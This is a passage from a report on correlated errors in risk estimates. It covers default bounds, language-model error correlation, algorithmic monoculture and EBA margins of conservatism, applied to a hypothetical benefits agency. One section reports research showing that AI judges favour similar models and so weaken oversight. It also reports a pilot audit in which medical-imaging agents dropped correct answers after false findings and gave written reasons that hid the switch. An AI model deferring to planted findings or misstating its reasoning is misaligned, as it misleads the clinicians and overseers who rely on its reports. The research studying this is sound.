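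To allow for dependence, Pluto and Tasche assume that the change in a borrower's assets over the year has a shared part and an individual part:

> change in assets = √*ρ* × *S* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *ξ*

Here *S* is a common factor, such as the state of the economy, and *ξ* is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution. A borrower defaults if the change falls below a threshold, which the model sets so that the average default rate over many years is *p*. The asset correlation *ρ* is the correlation between the changes in any two borrowers' assets. In a year with a given value of *S*, defaults are independent and each has this probability:

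> *p*(*S*) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √*ρ* × *S*)/√(1 − *ρ*))

Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If *p* is 2% and *ρ* is 12%, the default rate is 1.4% in a middling year (*S* = 0), 3.4% in a bad one (*S* = −1) and 7.3% in a very bad one (*S* = −2).

The probability that *n* borrowers all avoid default is (1 − *p*(*S*))^*n*, averaged over every possible *S*. The 95% upper bound is the *p* at which this average equals 5%. Pluto and Tasche set *ρ* at 12%, the lowest value in the formula that the international Basel II rules used for corporate loans, and obtained these bounds:

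| Confidence level | 300 borrowers, independent | 300 borrowers, correlated | 800 borrowers, independent | 800 borrowers, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.23% | 0.37% | 0.09% | 0.15% |
| 75% | 0.46% | 0.92% | 0.17% | 0.40% |
| 90% | 0.76% | 1.89% | 0.29% | 0.86% |
| 95% | 0.99% | 2.78% | 0.37% | 1.31% |
| 99% | 1.52% | 5.30% | 0.57% | 2.65% |
| 99.9% | 2.28% | 9.84% | 0.86% | 5.29% |

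If none of 300 borrowers defaults in a year, the correlation nearly triples the 95% upper confidence bound on their default rate, to 2.78%. At that rate, a year without defaults would occur about once in 4,700 years if defaults were independent. With the correlation, it would occur once in 20 years, because a good year lowers every borrower's risk. A record without defaults is therefore much weaker evidence of low risk when defaults are correlated.

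The 12% is an asset correlation, which describes the hidden changes in borrowers' finances, so it is not comparable with the 0.05 in the office example. The correlation between the defaults themselves is much lower, about 0.012 at a default rate of 1%.

The choice of confidence level also matters more when defaults are correlated. Raising the level from 50% to 99.9% increases the upper bound for 300 borrowers tenfold if defaults are independent, but 27-fold if they are correlated. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) finds the same pattern in other examples and offers an estimator that doesn't require choosing a confidence level. Its estimates fell between the 50% and 75% upper bounds when correlation was weak, and between the 75% and 90% bounds when it was stronger. Pluto and Tasche favour moderate confidence levels, below 95%.

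A longer record helps more than a larger one. Adding 500 borrowers in the same year reduces the 95% bound from 2.78% to 1.31%. Following the original 300 for five years without a default would reduce it to 0.37%, because the common factor takes a new value each year. That calculation assumes a correlation of 0.3 between conditions in adjacent years and less than 0.01 between the first year and the fifth. Pluto and Tasche describe these settings as purely illustrative.

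In the benefits example, the common factor could be the quality of a data feed used for every application. The agency has no standard value of *ρ* to use, and there is no particular reason to apply banking's 12% to payslips. It can still calculate its bound for several values of *ρ* to see how much the bound from a clean record depends on the assumption that errors are independent.

### Why estimated correlations are often too low

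A bank that wants to measure the asset correlation usually looks at how much its default rate varies from year to year. In a very large group of identical borrowers with independent defaults, the rate would hardly change. The standard method applies Φ⁻¹ to each year's default rate, calculates the variance *v* of the results, and estimates the correlation as:

> *ρ* = *v*/(1 + *v*)

Wosnitza gives two reasons why this estimate tends to be too low. The method is reliable only with a long series of annual rates, but EU rules require as little as five years of data, and banks rarely have more than 30. The method also assumes an unlimited number of borrowers with the same default probability. To get enough borrowers, banks often combine rating grades, which breaks the assumption of equal risk.

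Because nobody can observe the true correlation in a real portfolio, Wosnitza tested the method on simulated portfolios, each with 10,000 borrowers and 20 years of default rates. The simulations covered true correlations from 0% to 30%, average default rates from 0.5% to 8%, and varying differences in risk between borrowers, with 100 runs for each combination. The estimates tended to be too low at every default rate, and the shortfall grew as the true correlation rose and as the borrowers' risks differed more.

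Some banks try to correct the problem by using the upper end of a confidence interval for the correlation. With 20 years of data and an estimate of 5%, the upper end is about 10% for a 95% interval and about 13% for a 99% interval. Wosnitza found that neither interval's upper end fully corrects the bias. The intervals allow for chance variation in the yearly rates but are still calculated as if all borrowers were equally risky.

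Wosnitza instead proposes multiplying the estimate by the ratio of true to estimated correlation in comparable simulations. This correction is reasonable if the simulations resemble the bank's portfolio. However, the right ratio depends on the true correlation, which the bank doesn't know, and the simulated defaults all follow the common-factor model. A change in bankruptcy law, for example, could alter real default rates in ways the model leaves out.

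The agency could make a similar mistake with its offices. If it estimated the within-office correlation at 0.02 when the true value was 0.05, it would calculate an effective sample size of about 2,500 instead of 1,450. The actual coverage of its 95% interval would be about 86%, which is better than the 71% it would get by ignoring correlation but still too low. The error carries over to the upper bounds and margins of conservatism that an agency bases on such intervals.

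### The same average with a worse tail

Correlation between errors can make very bad years more likely without changing the expected number of wrongful refusals. An agency that wrongly refuses 400 people every year has the same average as one that has a one-in-ten chance each year of wrongly refusing 4,000 people and otherwise refuses nobody wrongly. An appeals office that can handle 1,000 cases a year would keep up with the first agency, but it would need four years to clear the backlog from one bad year at the second.

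Past results may not reveal the danger. The second agency would have a 59% chance of going five years without a wrongful refusal, and a 35% chance of going ten. After such a period, its managers might reasonably conclude that the system was safer than one that produced 400 wrongful refusals every year.

The common-factor model produces a less extreme version of this pattern. With an average error rate of 2%, a correlation of 12% and officers who catch 80% of errors, the agency would wrongly refuse fewer than about 290 people in half the years. It would wrongly refuse more than about 860 in one year in ten, and more than about 1,830 in one year in a hundred. Bad years could be worse than these figures because the calculation keeps the catch rate at 80% every year. If a faulty data feed also supplies the income figure on the officers' screens, they may approve nearly every wrong refusal it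 causes.

Errors with a common cause are, however, easier to correct once the cause is found. The agency can search its records for everyone affected by the faulty feed and reverse those decisions together, whereas it would have to find 400 unrelated mistakes one by one.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how many people a single fault can affect. To check the income people had reported while receiving benefits, the scheme took their annual income from tax records and, in many cases, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The scheme would treat that person's truthful reports of no income in the second half as false and calculate a debt. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed such debts, worth more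 than A$1.7 billion, from about 433,000 people.

These hundreds of thousands of mistakes were correlated because they came from the same calculation, which averaged earnings and went wrong for people whose earnings were uneven. Testing a few seasonal workers would probably have exposed the fault, but a test of only people with steady wages would have found no averaging errors, however many people it included.

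## Correlated errors across models and institutions

An organisation that doesn't fully trust one model can use another to check it. The benefits agency might run a model from a different supplier on every application and have senior staff decide any case on which the two disagree. This helps less the more often both models are wrong about the same application.

### What a second model adds

If each model is wrong with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the definition of correlation gives the probability that both are wrong:

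> joint error rate = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The *p*² is the rate for independent errors, and the rest is the effect of correlation. For models with different error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula becomes *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). The table shows two models that each give a yes-or-no answer and err in 5% of cases:

| Error correlation | Both wrong | First model's errors that the second exposes | Cases on which they disagree |
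|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 76% | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% | 4.8% |
| 0.8 | 4.1% | 19% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 0% |

A correlation of 0.5 makes joint errors about ten times as common as they would be if the models were independent. It also halves the number of disagreements, which a buyer could mistake for a sign that both models are accurate.

Suppose both of the agency's models wrongly recommend refusal in 2% of cases. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 40 applications a year. With a correlation of 0.5, they would both be wrong on 1,020. If staff settled every disagreement correctly and officers caught 40% of the shared errors, the agency would wrongly refuse about 24 people a year with independent errors and about 610 with correlated ones, compared with 1,200 with a single model. A second model is still worth having even with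 correlated errors, but the estimate of 610 may be too low, because officers might be less careful when two recommendations match than when they see only one.

### Measured similarity between language models

Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a measure of shared error has to allow for accuracy. Error consistency, an existing measure, does this:

> error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

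Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would agree on 82% of cases. If two models with the same accuracy agreed on 91%, their error consistency would be 0.5. When two models have the same error rate, this measure equals the *ρ* in the joint error formula.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined the measure for multiple-choice questions. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. They sorted 130 language models from a public leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty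 explains little of the trend.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong:

| Dataset | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

A model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because an odd human rating makes every model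 look wrong in the same direction.

The 60% agreement rate covers only questions that both models got wrong and does not account for how often that happens, so it is not a value of *ρ*. In a yes-or-no decision, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the rate would be 100% whatever the correlation.

Kim and colleagues also tested what predicts agreement on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. An agency that buys models from different suppliers may therefore find their errors less independent than it expects, especially if it chooses the most accurate model each time.

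Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this pattern. When the key is wrong, models that answer correctly are all marked wrong together. Suppose 2% of the answers in a key for yes-or-no questions were wrong, and two models independently erred on 3% of questions. Their measured error correlation would be about 0.37 instead of zero. An agency measuring the correlation between two of its own models' errors should first check the labels on the cases that both seem to get wrong.

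### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers have long studied whether separately written programs fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers at two universities to write the same missile-defence program and found that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which write and test software. They used five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages in various combinations to generate 69 programs. They then ran the 48 programs that passed a 200-case screening test on a million random inputs.

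On 429 inputs, at least two of the 48 programs failed together, compared with about 115 inputs expected if they failed independently. Twenty-seven programs never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and 121 of these failed on exactly the same inputs, an error correlation of 1. Using different agent systems helped little, since 55% of pairs from different systems had identical failures, compared with 65% of pairs from the same system.

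Most of the shared failures came from one geometry problem. The programs had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many calculated the circle through all three, which can be larger. Another part of the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. In a benefits office, an unclear rule about who counts as a household member could cause the same error in models from every supplier.

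Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for 10,469 of the 18,597 failures. The other programs averaged about 173 each. Voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

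### Capability, suppliers and simulated markets

When models' errors are correlated, each additional model adds less than the one before, as do additional cases from the same office. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) estimated the benefit of averaging for a set of seven language models. A single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of such models could not reduce it below 0.010, so even a very large panel would reduce variance only about as much as two independent models.

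To get these figures, the researchers gave each model 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of its trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They then correlated the remaining behaviour across all 21 pairs of models. Correlations were higher for pairs that scored higher on general capability tests, while sharing a provider made no significant difference.

The result for capability agrees with the leaderboard studies, but the result for providers is much weaker. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so if the seven came from that list, only three of the 21 pairs had the same provider. With so few pairs, the test could easily have missed a real effect. The 21 pairs are also not independent, because they reuse the same seven models. The remaining behaviour includes reasonable responses to price trends and cash limits, so it isn't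 necessarily wrong.

Ross and colleagues used a separate simulation of a market for one asset to see when similar behaviour does harm. Traders run by a language model replaced some or all of the traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, prices moved closer to the true value as the share of language-model traders rose. In another version, every language-model trader received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language-model traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders.

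The simulation shows that shared false information can turn useful agreement into a shared mistake. It tested only three models, so it provides little evidence that more capable models cause more damage. Each market contained a single language model, so the simulation did not test whether mixing suppliers would help. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that real markets are more complicated and that other fields may behave differently. In the benefits example, a second supplier's model would offer little protection against a faulty payroll feed if both models used that feed.

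### AI systems as reviewers

Organisations increasingly use language models to judge the output of other models. Correlated errors make this risky because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will mark the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues scored models by whether their answers matched those of a judge model. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

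If the benefits agency used a second model's answers as its labels, the measured error rate would be the rate at which the two models disagree. If each model were wrong on 2% of cases, the measured rate would be 3.9% if their errors were independent, 2.0% with a correlation of 0.5, and 0.8% with a correlation of 0.8. The 2.0% figure matches the true error rate, but the agency could not know that without some labels from people.

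Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when language models judged free-text answers. They compared nine judges with 39 models, and every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, but the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% versus 41%). The bias remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

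An AI reviewer can also give up a correct judgment when it receives a wrong one. Roy, Rashid and Mia tested this in a pilot audit of medical-imaging agents, which are language models that can call on other software. Each agent answered yes-or-no questions about radiology images and then received a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table covers only questions that the agent had first answered correctly:

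| Model | Correct answers abandoned after the tool's false finding | Correct answers abandoned after the "radiologist's" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong, so it may have resisted the tool by ignoring it altogether rather than by using good judgment. Sonnet 5 did not call the tool in seven of its 15 cases, so it never saw the false finding in those. In the other eight, it abandoned its correct answer three times.

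The columns may differ for several reasons. The agents requested the tool's findings and received them as structured data, while the radiologist's findings arrived as ordinary text that the agents could not avoid. The agents may have deferred to the supposed expert or to the format. The percentages are very uncertain because the pilot used only one company's models and 20 of the 251 planned questions.

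The agents' written reasons were little help in finding these errors, because the agents almost never mentioned a conflict with the false finding and often cited the image as the basis for the new, wrong answer. Instructing the agents to verify findings against the image reduced errors in three of the four models, but no reduction was significant after adjustment for multiple tests. An agency can avoid this kind of deference by withholding the first model's recommendation from the AI reviewer, as in a blind review by an officer, but any errors that the two models would make separately remain. The agency could plant errors among the cases to measure how many the AI reviewer catches.

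### When many institutions use one model

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of the same algorithm by many decision-makers. A fault in the algorithm then affects all of them at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even without such a fault, and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

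In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The evaluators make independent mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to any employer. Rankings vary at random, and a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates that it puts in the wrong order. For an evaluator, each such pair multiplies the probability by 0.5, and for the algorithm by 0.46. An evaluator then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. A firm's average hire is worth:

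| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and get 1.236 each, less than the 1.241 they would each get if both kept their own evaluators. If the shared ranking mistakenly places a candidate last, that candidate has no chance with either firm, whereas a separate evaluator might correct the mistake. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time when the firms share the algorithm and 11.6% when they use their own evaluators.

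Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the evaluators are, some algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because a rival with a more accurate ranking is more likely to have taken the best candidate.

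The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the firms' own evaluators. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator, because an independent opinion is worth having. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two. At that point, both firms would still do better if both used their own evaluators, because each would face a weaker rival. If the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than this, both firms adopt it and are still worse off than if neither had.

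The theorem does not show how often the paradox occurs. In the example, it arises only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. A more accurate algorithm improves hiring even when both firms use it. The model also assumes that firms compete for the same people. Benefits decisions have no direct equivalent, since approving one entitled applicant does not stop an agency from approving another.

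### People rejected by every system

Many critics of monoculture worry more about individuals than about average quality. If every employer or lender uses the same algorithm, someone it wrongly rejects is rejected everywhere. In 2023, Toups and colleagues analysed deployed machine-learning systems, and Ross and colleagues cite that study as evidence that related models produce similar outcomes across a market.

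Kim and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how many applicants would be rejected by every firm. Each firm used a language model to rank 60 real résumés for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview (0.75^20). When the 20 firms used a varied set of language models, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none. Using varied models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single shared model would cause, but still excluded far more applicants than independent decisions would. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case rejecting them was not an error.

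In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture raises the risk of exclusion at all. They argue that the outcome that matters is who gets a job, and that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how many algorithms firms use. With three candidates and two jobs, for example, one person is always left out. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one in three chance of being that person, whether or not the firms share a ranking.

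Hedden and Raghavan make a similar argument about groups. They conclude that using either one algorithm or many can exclude a group more often, depending on how biased the available algorithms are. Many algorithms may seem safer because all of them would have to be biased against the group, but a candidate whom every firm ranks second can still end up without a job if each firm hires a different first choice. They add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and correct.

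This reply is strong for hiring, where the number of places is roughly fixed, but much weaker for benefits and insurance claims, where an institution is supposed to approve everyone who qualifies. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would get jobs with varied algorithms, and they object only that this assumes extra jobs. That objection doesn't apply to entitlements, because the number of approvals isn't fixed. Credit falls somewhere in between. If two lenders each wrongly reject 5% of creditworthy applicants, 0.25% of those applicants will be rejected by both when the errors are independent, 2.6% when the correlation is 0.5, and 5% when the lenders share a model. Varied models would also give people who cannot repay more chances of a loan.

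Hedden and Raghavan accept that several independent algorithms contain more information than one equally accurate algorithm and are more likely to try candidates about whom little is known. A single algorithm that combined all of them could do at least as well, though it is unclear whether competing firms could build one in practice. Variety alone is also not enough. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, firms hired the best-rated applicants most often when they used the latest models, because these were more accurate, even though they were also more correlated than a random selection of models.

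### Whether people absorb the models' errors

Correlated errors across models would do more damage if people who consulted the models adopted those errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

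The 0.77 correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. On questions that resolve "yes" half the time, two unrelated sets of forecasts, each with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, would have an error correlation of about 0.86. The comparison with human forecasters is useful only if their correlations were calculated the same way.

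To test whether the models influenced people's forecasts, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the outcomes. After adjustment for the outcomes, each 10-point gap between the models' forecast and the earlier human forecast was associated with a shift of only 0.2 points towards the models' forecast (95% interval −0.3 to 0.7).

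This result does not rule out influence, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The study also compared human forecasts from early 2023 with those of models from 2025, which the forecasters could not have consulted. Metaculus forecasters were far more accurate than the models and had little reason to follow them. A benefits officer who sees a recommendation on every case is in a very different position, so the automation-bias experiments are better evidence for that setting.

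Shared errors can also come from people. Before ChatGPT, the human forecasters' biases across five topics correlated strongly with the models' (0.87), which suggests that the models learned some of their biases from human writing. The correlation later fell to −0.28, but neither figure is reliable with only five topics.

### Training models to fail on different cases

Institutions that must learn from the same data can still try to avoid failing the same people. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study how to train several accurate models that are rarely all wrong about the same case. How to do this depends on where the errors come from.

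Many training methods use random numbers, for example to set a model's starting values. If 20% of random starts produced a model that misjudged a particular applicant, whatever the training sample, three models trained from independent starts would all misjudge that applicant 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If instead 20% of training samples produced the error, whatever the random start, three models trained on the same sample would all misjudge the applicant 20% of the time. Retraining them on that sample from new random starts would not lower this rate, but training each model on an independent sample would lower it to 0.8%.

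Cohen and colleagues show that retraining on the same sample can reduce joint errors if the training method is replicable, meaning that with the same random numbers it usually produces the same model from different samples. Because the sample hardly affects the result, most remaining errors must depend on the random numbers, which an institution can easily change. They prove that for such methods the chance of a joint error on a case falls exponentially with the number of models, provided a single model is not too likely to get that case wrong. They add that this is useful only to institutions that need replicable methods anyway. An institution that only wants fewer joint errors on average may do better to split its data and train a separate model on each part. Both approaches apply to models that institutions train themselves, so neither would help an agency that buys a finished model.

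No training method can make up for people who are missing from the data. If a group makes up one in 1,000 applicants, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of its members, and every model trained on that sample may be inaccurate for that group. Reducing the chance to 1% requires a sample of about 4,600, and each further tenfold reduction requires about 2,300 more applicants. An agency that knows which group is missing can add far fewer cases by collecting them directly from that group than by enlarging the whole sample.

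## Combining the sources into an uncertainty band

The agency estimates 400 wrongful refusals a year from an error rate of 2% and a miss rate of 20%, both of which are uncertain. Some of this uncertainty should change the agency's best estimate, while the rest should only widen the range around it.

Correlated errors in the test set widen the uncertainty interval. They widened the interval for the error rate to between 1.3% and 2.7% but left the estimate at 2%. Having few cases from a subgroup also widens the interval for that subgroup's error rate without shifting the estimate.

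Distribution shift can change the best estimate and widen the range around it. If the agency knows that a recession has brought in more complex applications, its best estimate becomes 3.5%. If a recession is only possible, the best estimate stays at 2%, but the range should extend far enough to allow for one.

The miss rate for human review is assumed to be 20%. A test with planted errors might replace this with a higher measured rate, which would have its own interval.

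### Correcting before widening

Suppose the recession has arrived and the agency knows that its error rate is now about 3.5%. If it kept the old estimate of 2% and added 1.5 points in each direction, it would publish a range of 0.5% to 3.5%. The true rate would have about an even chance of lying above that range, and the agency would have good reason to rule out much of the range. If it instead corrected the estimate to 3.5%, the interval would be about 2.7% to 4.3%, assuming the test cases are independent.

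A correction for labelling mistakes is also uncertain. Suppose the agency rechecks 1,000 of the 4,900 test recommendations labelled as sound and finds that ten were wrong. Applying that rate to all 4,900 raises the estimated error rate from 2% to about 3%. But the exact interval for ten errors in 1,000 cases runs from 0.5% to 1.8%, so the agency should add one point to its estimate and allow for roughly another 0.8 points above that.

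### The margin of conservatism in banking

Bank regulation in the EU requires the same order. Some banks calculate how much capital they need from their own estimates of the probability of default (PD) and the share of a loan they lose when a borrower defaults (loss given default, or LGD). Lower estimates usually mean less capital, so regulators want banks to allow for weaknesses in their data. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that develops common banking rules, explains how in its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017).

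A bank first corrects known biases as far as it can. The correction may raise or lower the figure, but the bank must provide evidence that it produces a more accurate one, which the guidelines call the best estimate. The bank then adds a margin of conservatism, an amount that allows for the weaknesses that remain. The margin has three categories:

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
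| A | Deficiencies in data and methods | Missing default dates, outdated ratings, reliance on external data |
| B | Changes in practice and other sources of uncertainty | New lending standards, new laws, borrowers unlike those in the data |
| C | General estimation error | Chance variation in an estimate based on limited data |

To identify deficiencies, banks must consider problems found by their own model reviewers, their auditors and outside reviewers, and check at least 11 possible sources of uncertainty in category A and four in category B. Each deficiency belongs in only one category, so that the bank doesn't count it twice. *Model deficiencies and margin of conservatism* (2024), a separate set of rules for firms, defines its groups A and B in almost the same words.

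For categories A and B, the margin covers whatever uncertainty a correction leaves or creates. If no correction is possible, it covers the uncertainty from the deficiency itself. In an example from the EBA, a new rule changes which overdue payments count towards a default. The bank has stored only monthly balances, so it cannot tell exactly when past borrowers would have been 90 days overdue under the new rule. It runs the old and new rules side by side, calculates how much the number of defaults changes, and adjusts its historical records accordingly. It could then base the margin on a 90% confidence interval around the average of the new default rates.

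The margin for category C reflects how much the estimate would vary by chance. The EBA chose not to prescribe a variance formula because one might have produced disproportionate margins for loans that rarely default.

The final margin is the simple sum of A, B and C. The EBA acknowledges that these categories are not independent, because a correction under A or B can also affect the general estimation error. It chose a simple sum for consistency and to avoid too much complexity, but banks may use other methods to combine deficiencies within a category.

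In the benefits example, the choice of method changes the upper value by half a point. Sampling error adds 0.7 points to the agency's error rate, and a possible recession adds 1.5. The simple sum is 2.2 points, which gives an upper value of 4.2%. Treating the two as independent would give √(0.7² + 1.5²), or about 1.7 points, and an upper value of 3.7%.

A bank can reduce the margins for A and B, eventually to zero, once it has fixed the deficiencies in every part of the system they affected. It needs a plan to fix them within a reasonable time, because adding a margin does not excuse it from doing so. The margin for C can shrink as data accumulate but must stay above zero. The bank's internal reports must also show the three categories separately.

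Banks may use the best estimate without the margin for internal purposes, but they must include the margin when they calculate capital. A benefits agency could similarly use its best estimate to plan how many appeals staff it needs and the upper end of its range to choose safeguards.

### Fitting the four weaknesses into the categories

Distribution shift fits category B well. The EBA's list includes changes in the legal environment, which correspond to a new savings limit. It also includes differences between current borrowers and those in the data, which correspond to a new mix of applications. If the agency had tested the model on its supplier's data, the resulting uncertainty would belong in category A.

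Small samples from some groups belong in category C, but a margin for the whole population can be far too small for a subgroup. The EBA requires a category C margin for each calibration segment, a set of borrowers whose estimates the bank calibrates together. If the agency treated all its applicants as one segment, the margin for sampling error would be 0.7 points, but for disabled applicants under 25, the upper bound of 5.7% is 3.7 points above the estimate. If nobody recorded which applicants were disabled, the missing data would belong in category A.

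Correlated errors also belong in category C, provided the bank or agency accounts for them when calculating the interval. But banks calibrate their default estimates to a long-run average, and a margin around an average doesn't show how bad a single year could be. An agency whose applications all depend on one data feed should also report a figure for a bad year.

Human review fits poorly into the EBA's list of sources, because none of them covers employees who accept wrong outputs. An unmeasured catch rate could count as a deficiency in the data, and a sudden rise in officers' workload could count as a change in internal processes. But automation bias may have affected the officers from the start, so it need not involve any change. The guidelines treat human judgment mainly as a way to improve a model. For example, bank staff may override a borrower's rating when the model cannot account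 for the borrower's circumstances. Banks also usually learn whether their borrowers default, while many of the agency's wrongful refusals are never discovered.

The agency should therefore estimate the miss rate separately instead of adding a margin for human review to the model's error rate. Banks do something similar with the probability of default and the share of the loan lost. They give each its own best estimate and margin, then multiply the two quantities to calculate expected loss.

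### The combined range

For the error rate, the low value of 1.3% is the lower end of the clustered sampling interval. The high value of 4.2% is the upper end, 2.7%, plus 1.5 points for a recession. The miss rate ranges from the agency's original assumption of 20% to 60%. Multiplying the low values together and then the high values gives:

> 100,000 × 0.013 × 0.20 = 260 wrongful refusals a year
>
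> 100,000 × 0.042 × 0.60 = 2,520 wrongful refusals a year

The reported 400 is only 140 above the bottom of this range and 2,120 below the top, because the agency assumed that no shift would occur and chose the lowest value in the miss-rate range. With a miss rate of 40%, the midpoint of that range, the estimate would be 800 even without a recession.

This range has no confidence level because only the sampling interval has one. The 1.5 points come from a hypothetical recession, and the 60% is an assumption based on experiments with other people. The number of wrongful refusals could also exceed the top of the range. Inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment missed about 80% of wrong suggestions, and if the officers missed the same share, they would wrongly refuse 3,360 people at an error rate of 4.2%.

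Changing one source at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Source | Values used | Wrongful refusals a year | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered sampling | Error rate 1.3% to 2.7%, miss rate 20% | 260 to 540 | 280 |
| Distribution shift | Error rate 2% to 3.5%, miss rate 20% | 400 to 700 | 300 |
| Human review | Error rate 2%, miss rate 20% to 60% | 400 to 1,200 | 800 |
| All three | Error rate 1.3% to 4.2%, miss rate 20% to 60% | 260 to 2,520 | 2,260 |

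Human review contributes the most uncertainty. The three upward changes (140, 300 and 800) add up to 1,240, but the combined range extends 2,120 above the reported figure. The other 880 arise because the terms multiply, so an increase in the share of errors that officers miss does more damage when the model also makes more errors.

### Stacking and simulation

The range from 260 to 2,520 comes from stacking, which sets every input to its most favourable value and then every input to its least favourable one. The method is simple and easy to check, but it can give a very wide range because it combines extremes that seldom occur together. If three independent inputs each had a 2.5% chance of exceeding their high values, all three would exceed them together about once in 64,000 times.

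Simulation accounts for how likely different combinations of input values are. A computer draws a value for each input from its probability distribution, multiplies the values and records the result. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the uncertainty band.

To combine the sources, the agency could draw the original error rate from a normal distribution with a mean of 2% and a standard error of 0.37 points. It could then add a shift of between 0 and 1.5 points and draw a miss rate of between 20% and 60%, treating every value in each range as equally likely. If it drew the three inputs independently, the results would average 1,100 wrongful refusals, and the middle 95% of them would run from about 480 to 1,940.

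But the inputs may not be independent. A recession brings in complex applications, which officers also find harder to judge, and a larger workload gives them less time for each one. The agency can represent this by using a single draw to set both the shift and the miss rate, so that when one is high in its range the other is equally high:
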